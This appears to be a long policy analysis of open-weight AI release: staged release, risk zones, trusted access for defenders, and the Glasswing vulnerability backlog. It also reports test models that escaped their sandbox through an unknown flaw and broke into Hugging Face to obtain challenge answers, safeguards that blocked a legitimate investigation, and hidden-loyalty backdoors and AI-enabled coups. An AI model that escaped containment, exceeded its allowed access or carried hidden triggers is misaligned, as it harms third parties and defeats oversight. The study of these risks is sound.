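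Delaying a release achieves little by itself. In the earlier invented example, releasing the model's weights added $16 million a year to the harm from fraud, so holding them back for two weeks would prevent about $600,000 of it. A delay prevents more harm than that only if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses that would otherwise have remained.

Staged release is meant to make better use of the time before a model's weights are released. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which developed the open-weight model Inkling, describes what each stage can contribute. Defenders get the model early to find and repair weaknesses. Some of them then fine-tune it to build tools that detect attacks, and approved safety researchers study its internals. The public gets access to a monitored service before the weights are released, so the developer can see how people try to misuse the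 model while it can still stop them.

Hosted fine-tuning falls between the monitored service and publication. It gives customers much of what they want from open weights, while the developer can still cut off anyone who abuses the model. But it also lets malicious customers get more out of the model than they could through a chat window.

Thinking Machines proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It acknowledges that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should halt progress. The company could release its Inkling model without answering these questions because Inkling was not at the frontier. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test the model and trained away its refusals, then published the weights after finding that they would not materially increase the risk from existing open-weight models.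 That reasoning won't apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous level.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, and Z.ai published a method for making this choice. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is guidance for developers and covers only models near the frontier. It asks them to consider four dimensions together:

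- **Deployment environment** means where people run the model and under what constraints. A closed developer can impose the same limits on all its customers. A downloaded model may run in a hospital, a bank or a criminal's server room.
- **Threat source** means who or what could cause the harm, including accidents and faults in the model. Among people, the framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like a developer's own. These groups can help one another, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users.
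- **Enabling capability** means what the model can do towards a harm without safeguards. For an open-weight model, testers should measure this after the most effective fine-tuning that a well-resourced attacker could manage.
- **Societal resilience** means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Secure software raises it, as does checking orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release would create more risk than society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai offer no formula for making this comparison and recommend one overall judgment instead of a separate test for each dimension.

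Under the framework, an open model should cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and run it unsupervised. A simple calculation, which is not in the framework, shows how much lower. Suppose a closed service's safeguards stop a share s of attempted misuse, and an attacker with a downloaded copy faces no safeguards. The closed model can then be 1/(1 − s) times as dangerous as the open one and leave the same risk. That is ten times as dangerous if the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, but only twice if they stop half. A regulator therefore has to test the safeguards of closed models before deciding how much stricter to be with open ones. Resilience can narrow the difference, since defenders can also adapt an open model and run it on their own systems.

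The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with proper documentation, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously alters the model. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer chooses staged release, structured access, approved downloads or a hosted service while it evaluates whether to publish the weights. A model enters the red zone if it crosses a "red line", a level of danger fixed in advance for a field such as hacking or biology. The developer then suspends the release until it has reassessed the model. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining measures are outside the developer's control, such as takedowns by hosting websites and stronger defences.

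Concordia AI and Z.ai list the spread of power among the benefits of openness, but their framework sorts models into zones by risk alone. A model in the yellow zone with ten good substitutes gets the same treatment as one on which forty governments would depend. Z.ai would also classify its own models under the framework it helped write. A regulator would have to consider how many substitutes a model has and who would depend on it, and would need someone other than the developer to assign the zone.

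### Placing a model in a zone

Since the framework has no numerical limits, the regulator must set them. Suppose a developer wants to publish a hypothetical coding model called Heron. Before seeing any results, the regulator decides to rate Heron red if it can complete an attack on a defended network without help. Heron is green if it cannot do this and the flaws it could exploit add up to no more than 2,500 "flaw-days" a year. A flaw-day is one day on which one such flaw remains unfixed on most users' machines.

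Testers remove Heron's refusals and spend $2 million fine-tuning it for hacking. It fails in all 20 attempts on the defended network. It uses published security fixes to build working attacks on 24% of the flaws they repair, compared with 20% for the best open-weight model already available. Software makers publish 200 such fixes a year, which take an average of 60 days to reach most users.

Heron could therefore exploit 200 × 0.24 × 60 = 2,880 flaw-days a year, which puts it in the yellow zone. The existing model could exploit 2,400. The regulator allows a hosted service and gives software maintainers access first. It also orders more attempts on the defended network, because 20 failures in a row rule out only success rates above 14%, at 95% confidence.

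Suppose software makers improve their automatic updates so that fixes reach most users in 30 days. The total falls to 1,440 and Heron moves to green, although the model has not changed. If another attempt on the defended network succeeded, Heron would move to red. A higher refusal rate in the version offered for release would not move it, because an attacker could remove the refusals.

The choice is harder if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model while fixes still take 60 days. Attackers would then have 2,880 flaw-days to exploit, which is over the regulator's limit, but withholding Heron would no longer reduce that total. The regulator would do better to allow publication and work on speeding up updates.

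### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. The company trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability then developed "faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2, and 54.4% on a test of exploiting them, up from 24.4%. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and 78.0% on the same tests, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

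When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it gave access first to selected security partners. It then widened access and added an API before releasing the weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weight release to 25 August, while KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates it to 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as a reason to delay an open release.

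The delay gave the partners a short head start, but most of the controls ended when the delay did. Z.ai had promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. After publication, the company could enforce that restriction, screen requests and monitor the model's work only on its own service. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit from it. By 2 September, people had downloaded the model more than 94,000 times.

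Before finishing its safety assessments, Z.ai had also announced how long the delay would be. A staged release needs a real possibility that the next stage won't happen; otherwise it only delays the release while tests are run.

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary controls with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 failed to hijack any target in the joint British and American tests. Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on Z.ai's exploitation test, compared with 32.2% for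 Kimi K3, and later built working attacks on Firefox.

One control remained after publication. Under the licence, a company that sells access to the model must pass a security review before commercial use if it and its affiliates together have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. noze notes that Z.ai decides what the review covers. The review could protect many people, since the largest hosts have the most customers. But those hosts are also the best equipped to notice abuse, while smaller hosts need no review and a criminal would ignore the licence. The clause gives Z.ai leverage over large cloud companies whether or not the review improves safety. It doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that people had downloaded almost five times as often as the larger model by early September.

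### Tiers that tighten with danger

GLM-5.3's developer chose its own release stages, but the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants common standards to determine such stages. In its tiered approach, AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biosecurity to set risk thresholds and test methods. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues would let credentialed researchers download it, much as medical researchers apply to use the health records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use it without giving them access to the weights.

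Tiered access addresses the complaint that one rule can't suit every model. It does less to prevent concentration of power, because access narrows just as models become most valuable. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think managing risk well may require accepting this. A regulator who accepts it still has to control the few organisations in the top tier, and the tiers provide no way to do so.

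The comparison with medical databases also has limits, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge when they call for careful new design. A researcher who leaks health records seriously wrongs the people in them, but one who leaks the weights of a dangerous model makes its abilities available to everyone who wants them.

### Sharing code among those who qualify

Under "regulated source", a 2023 forum proposal, a public body would set open standards for how organisations behave and what they may use AI for. Organisations that met the standards would have to share their AI code and technical knowledge with one another, and nobody else would receive it. The author hoped this would slow the race between developers, since a firm gains little by rushing ahead if its rivals soon get its work. The author compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and supports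 peaceful uses of nuclear technology, but knew of no power the agency has to distribute private technology.

One reader objected that this would centralise AI more than closed development does. A closed developer can build a model and choose who uses it without permission, but under regulated source it would need the public body's approval. The author replied that AI would spread more widely among competent organisations if the standards did not favour a few large companies. Government, academic and civil-society representatives could check one another inside the body, and the courts could check it.

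The author may be right that more organisations would have the technology. If four firms hold frontier models and 40 organisations would meet the standard, the number would rise tenfold. But the objection is right about who controls access, because a single body could exclude any of the 40. The US directive of June 2026 showed how suddenly officials can use such a power. Independent appeals would help, though an excluded firm could fall behind while it waited for a ruling.

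Compulsory sharing would also remove the lead that lets developers recover the cost of training. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer needed a six-month lead over its rivals to recover $6 billion. Under regulated source it might have no lead, so governments would probably have to finance the largest models. Another reader saw little difference between the proposal and nationalising AI.

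### Licensed specialists and open generalists

Under the "open agency" design, separate companies or non-profits would build specialist AI models for fields such as virology and rocketry, and a regulator would approve each model. These models would omit dangerous knowledge or restrict it to users with security clearance. General models would answer broader requests by calling on the specialist models, and anyone could publish a general model if its developer had not trained it on deep specialist knowledge. Antitrust agencies would keep the specialist suppliers independent of one another.

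The proposal has two large drawbacks, both of which its author accepted. Requiring approval would leave a few suppliers dominating each field, and the state would have to monitor computing extensively to stop people from building unapproved models. Chips might have to check that a model was approved before running it.

The design also depends on general models staying general, but GLM-5.3 suggests they won't. Z.ai made it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, with further training on coding and security tasks. Under the open agency rules, GLM-5.2 might have qualified as an open general model. Z.ai, or anyone else with the weights and enough computing power, could then have turned it into an unlicensed model specialized in hacking.

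The design suits biology better than cybersecurity, because developers can filter out facts about pathogens more easily than hacking skills. Removable modules could supply the licensed specialists. However, an open general model could still use those facts if someone put them in a prompt.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

American developers want to cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats, but they fear that competition law forbids it. Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting companies that cooperate on security from antitrust liability. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators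 had assessed the risk.

The Manhattan Institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would qualify. They must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. Some models probably do qualify, because GLM-5.3 is already available and an equally capable American model would add little to the risk of misuse. But this reasoning judges safety against the latest Chinese model. Under a cap on total risk, both models might be too dangerous, and evaluators would then have to deal with a company that has a release date to meet.

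The companies may also be able to get what they want without publishing anything. Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect cooperation on safety by adapting existing law, perhaps using the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information as a model. That would make the offer in the proposed trade worth much less. Even a narrow exemption would need monitoring, because rivals who agree to hold back a risky model are also agreeing to restrict supply.

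Despite these problems, the trade is the only one of the four proposals that gives closed developers a commercial reason to publish. A regulator could withdraw the protection from any company that stopped. Customers would still have to rent the best models but would have a regular supply of slightly weaker ones that nobody could take away.

### When the gate itself fails

All these arrangements give somebody the power to decide which models can be released. OpenAI and Anthropic both favour closer scrutiny of open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which revives the worry about regulatory capture. Capture can happen without a conspiracy. For example, a seemingly neutral rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude every open-weight model, however weak. Before adopting a rule, a regulator could test it on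 models already on the market. If harmless translation models fail because anyone can download them, while closed models with easily bypassed safeguards pass, the rule distinguishes between business models rather than levels of danger.

Leaks are a particular problem for approved downloads. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The risk rises quickly with the number of copies. If each approved organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 organisations and 63% with 200. Approving more organisations to reduce concentration therefore makes the control more likely to fail altogether. After a leak, a ban on possessing the weights restrains only people who obey it, so the regulator should treat the model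 as published and let defenders use it.

Restrictions can also outlast their purpose. An official who permits a release that leads to a disaster will get the blame, but few people will notice the businesses and research that a restriction prevented. OpenAI ended its restriction on GPT-2 within the year, but a government body may have less reason to do so. An expiry date would help, as long as it doesn't automatically trigger publication of the weights, which can't be reversed. When the restriction expires, the model could instead move to the next stage that the developer can still reverse, such as hosted fine-tuning, and releasing the weights would require a new decision.

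The capability lag is one basis for setting the date of that decision. If an open-weight equivalent is likely to appear in about six months, a restriction that lasts longer than that will probably prevent little further misuse, while the people who rent the model become more dependent on its owner.

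## Preparing defenders before open models catch up

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the capability lag an "adaptation buffer". During the lag, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and still have time to prepare.

Toner prefers preparation to a permanent ban because reproducing an existing ability gets cheaper over time, even though the best model costs more to train each year. A government trying to keep one hacking ability out of circulation for good could at first watch a few large data centres, but would eventually have to watch gaming computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. AI doesn't depend on any material that is as hard to get around, so any controls would keep weakening.

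Toner supports short delays, which lengthen the buffer before open models catch up, and better forecasts, which let defenders start preparing sooner. The buffer may still be too short. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) groups preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy it afterwards. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order, a software maker can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and a hospital can keep backups to restore its records after an attack.

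Software defenders have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, fix it and get the fix onto users' machines. To finish before an open-weight model catches up, they need:

time to find + time to confirm + time to fix + time to install ≤ capability lag

Suppose these steps take 30, 30, 14 and 60 days, for a total of 134. Open models have measured lags of about four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. With a seven-month lag, defenders would finish more than two months before open models caught up, but with a four-month lag they would finish two weeks too late. Using a model that found every flaw instantly would shorten the work by only 30 days.

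### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models before long and wanted the makers of important software to fix such flaws first.

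Eleven outside companies and foundations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners used the model through Anthropic or large cloud services and did not receive its weights.

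On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in industries mostly missing from the original group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

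### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity in about a month, according to the May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and most of the findings were still unresolved. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Maintainers normally had 90 days before Anthropic made a flaw public, so many patches were not yet due. But several maintainers said they lacked the people to keep up, and some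 asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, the backlog had grown. These figures cover flaws of every severity:

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November counts of reports and patches come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

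Some of the backlog consists of false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Six were real but minor, and nine still needed a decision, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

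The number of fixes is also in dispute. VulnCheck found 217 in Anthropic's public ledger the day the dashboard showed 629. Delays in publishing details might explain part of the gap, but Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September. Even if the higher figure is right, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge the project. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He may have been right about that, but CAISI's tests in July showed that Mythos Preview was much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws.

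Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), it has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Both changes get information to maintainers sooner, but they leave more of the checking to people who are often volunteers.

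Companies that own their software can fix flaws more easily because the people who receive a report can usually change the code themselves. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but that figure doesn't show how well the partners kept up with repairs.

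VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. This is evidence against the most alarming accounts, but weaker evidence about the future. Attackers had only recently been able to download a model as good as GLM-5.3 at building exploits, and defenders may have fixed some flaws before anyone could use them.

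A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched once a fix has landed after the report, which may be long before users update. Publishing a fix can even increase the danger for users who are slow to update, since a model can work backwards from the fix to build an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to install updates faster and to adopt protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings, stronger login checks and detailed logs.

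Defenders had used the lag to find flaws in open-source software but had not finished repairing them by early September. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after Glasswing began. By 8 September, the scan had produced 26,153 possible flaws, fewer than a tenth of which had reached a maintainer, and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches.

### The attack on Hugging Face

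An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that defenders can also be refused help from the best models when they need it (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 16 July 2026).

The attack began with a malicious dataset. Two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets let the attacker run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then took control at the server level, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole campaign, using many short-lived computing environments.

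Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. They found no evidence that the attacker had altered any public models or datasets.

The staff still had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first submitted the material to leading closed models through commercial APIs. It contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual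 days, and no credentials or attack data left the company.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in public products. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an intermediary program. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that program, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the challenges.

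Hugging Face's fuller timeline, reproduced in part in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or nearly three a minute. The only customer content the agent read was five datasets that appeared related to the challenges. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity by the test agents on 27 June, but OpenAI staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

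Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which relaxes safeguards for approved security teams, but only after the attack. Justin Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a US ban on Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face the one it used.

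The incident doesn't show that only an open-weight model could have done the work. A closed model with relaxed safeguards might have done it as well or better, but nobody reported giving one the same log. Hugging Face also has specialist engineers and its own computing hardware, whereas a small hospital could download GLM-5.2 and have nobody able to run it. The attacking models were closed and were being tested by their own developer, so the incident can't show how much open-weight models help criminals. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

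### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, 25 companies and organisations issued the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". By 3 August, more than 270 had signed. The signatories, including Nvidia, argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They added that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since such models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. OpenAI's escaped test was a recent example.

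In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly while a defence could take years to deploy. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions, and supported making it mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

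Amodei overstated the signatories' certainty, which makes part of this disagreement look larger than it is. They wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But their letter discusses cyberattacks and never mentions biology, so it leaves his strongest objection unanswered. Amodei's reply doesn't address the problem Hugging Face had just described, in which the attacker had a capable model without safeguards and the defender didn't have one.

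Both sides had money at stake. Besides Nvidia, the signatories included Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing power, and Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Anthropic sells security products built on its closed models. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal.

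Commercial interest doesn't neatly predict who signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's largest closed-model rivals, signed after initially staying out. Eight of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners also signed because they wanted the law to allow open alternatives, even though they already had access to Mythos Preview.

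### Why biology needs earlier preparation

A defender who fixes a software flaw can protect every user who installs the update, but an attacker needs only one flaw that remains. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker's model has a 20% chance of finding each one that remains. If defenders fix 90, the attacker still has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 20%.

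That example assumes that the remaining flaws are as easy to find as the ones already fixed. If defenders searched with a stronger model than the attacker has, they probably fixed the easy ones first, and the attacker would be less likely to find one that remains. This is the best argument for giving defenders a restricted model early. The advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up, and it doesn't protect machines that never receive the fixes.

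Biological defences take longer to deploy than software fixes. A software company can send an update to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine maker has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine before health workers can give it to people. Amodei described defence against an engineered virus as a multi-year task even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A six-month lag before open models catch up, which could be enough to repair an important program, would therefore be too short to develop a vaccine and protect a population.

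Biological preparation therefore has to start before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker might use. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing treatments that work against many viruses, though she is not a biosecurity expert and offers only a sketch. A stockpile can help from the first days of an outbreak, but only if a government has paid for it in advance.

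Toner also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA. Before shipping, a supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the customer got help from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook, so it remains useful after a model's release. It can fail if even one supplier doesn't screen, because an attacker will look for that supplier.

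Suppliers who screen orders can stop an attack before defenders need a vaccine, if the attacker must buy material the suppliers can recognise. Screening will do much less if future models can show someone how to make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, as Amodei fears. A regulator should find out whether a particular model can do this before treating a six-month delay as adequate for biology.

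### Trusted access and the defenders it misses

Giving restricted models to vetted defenders helps them without arming everyone else, but somebody has to choose the defenders. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June, when its Glasswing programme had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, the programme would have reached 0.2% of them.

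Anthropic opened a wider programme on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which includes recent Mythos models:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and building exploits | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
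| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

This reaches many more people than Glasswing did. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can now apply, and a company doing what Hugging Face did in July would fit the Defense tier. Such a company should still apply before an attack, since the two-day target is almost half the length of the recorded attack on Hugging Face.

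Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved users' legitimate work. Most of these users must also let Anthropic retain their usage data so that it can watch for abuse. That is a reasonable condition for a dangerous model, but Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because the company's credentials never left its own machines. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control.

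A list based on importance also leaves predictable gaps. Anthropic first looked for organisations whose failure could harm millions, which made sense when it could admit only a few. A town's water company may serve too few people to qualify, yet an attacker with a cheap model can try thousands of such targets. These organisations depend on their suppliers to fix the software and often lack the staff to install the fixes. Foreign defenders also risk losing access, as they did when the US directive of June 2026 cut them off from Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

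One alternative is to give defenders a model's results without letting them give it instructions. In August, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is safer because the customer can't ask the model to build an attack. It also suits organisations with no AI specialists. But it helps only with tasks the product's designers anticipated, so an investigator facing an unusual attack may still need a model they can question directly.

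The same announcement offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The credits cover a model's work, including writing patches and automating some checks, but not the time a maintainer spends deciding whether those patches are safe. Glasswing has struggled to keep up with this kind of work. A government that wanted to speed up repairs could pay maintainers directly.

### Measuring whether preparation keeps pace

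Developers like to publish the number of flaws their models have found, but a regulator needs to know how many users are protected. Suppose software makers have fixed 80% of the serious flaws they know about, and each fix has reached 70% of the machines that need it. Then only 56% of the necessary repairs are in place. Fixing every known flaw would raise that figure to only 70% unless software makers also got more people to update.

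The regulator could ask software makers for this figure every month, along with the number of confirmed flaws they haven't yet fixed. A growing backlog would show that maintainers need help fixing flaws more than they need another scan. Independent checks of a random sample would keep false alarms and exaggerated severity ratings from distorting the count.

Testers could also use the best available open-weight model, with its refusals removed, to attack fully updated copies of important systems. If the model gets in through a known flaw, the defenders have a problem with installation or settings. If it finds a new flaw, their earlier search missed it. Repeating the test whenever a stronger open-weight model appears would show whether defenses are improving faster than the models.

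Hugging Face's experience suggests an exercise for defenders. A hospital or power company could receive a realistic attack log on a Saturday and have to analyse it with the models and staff it has. If a closed service blocks the request, or nobody knows how to start the local model, the organisation can fix the problem before a real attack.

For biology, inspectors could place disguised test orders with DNA suppliers and record how many are shipped. They could also measure how many days a health agency takes to distribute masks or begin producing a new vaccine. If a fifth of suppliers shipped the test orders, the regulator would have a specific weakness to fix before allowing the release of a model that could help someone exploit it.

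## Limiting the power of those who keep closed models

A law that keeps dangerous models closed also has to bind the people who hold them. While defenders prepare for open models to catch up, the developer of a restricted model has an ability that almost nobody else has. A ban on publishing the weights protects that advantage, and the developer's government may try to use the model too. If the law restrains only outsiders, the developer's executives could use the full model for things they would never let a customer do, without anyone outside the company knowing.

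### How a few people could take over a country

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the worst abuse of control over closed models, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize control of a state. Davidson, a research fellow at Forethought, also discussed the argument on the AXRP podcast, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

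Coups are difficult today because whoever attempts one needs soldiers to follow orders, police to make arrests and officials to keep the government running. Any of these people may refuse, and the more of them a plotter has to recruit, the more likely it is that one will warn somebody.

An illegal order can fail if the people needed to carry it out refuse, but AI could remove that obstacle by doing their jobs. Suppose an army replaces most of its drone pilots, analysts and supply staff with AI systems that obey the head of state. An illegal order that once needed the cooperation of thousands of people might then need only a few technicians. Mainly people who already lead a government or an army could use AI this way.

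A company executive or senior engineer could instead give a model a hidden loyalty. Whoever controls training could teach the model to behave normally in every test but to serve that person once it receives a certain signal. An army that bought weapons running on this model would be arming that person. If AI systems helped to train the next model, they could pass the loyalty on, and fewer people would be able to notice.

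A few people could also have sole use of the strongest systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. Even if they commanded nobody at first, they could use this lead to gather money, secrets and influence until they could seize power, while the legislators and judges meant to check them had only older models.

Much of this concerns AI that could replace people across a whole government, which has not happened anywhere. The evidence for hidden loyalties is more concrete. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Lasting loyalty to a person would be harder to instil than a reaction to a date, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have a hidden trigger.

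One objection is that armies adopt technology slowly and can keep people in command of their weapons. That would help while it lasted, but an army would be under pressure to automate if its rivals did so faster. AI could also help someone gain power without robots. For example, a president could use it to monitor opponents and find pretexts for prosecuting them, with far fewer investigators than this would take today.

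Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to train models to refuse to take part, which would restore some of the resistance that human staff once provided. But the people who control training can make a version that doesn't refuse, and in a constitutional crisis each side claims the law supports it.

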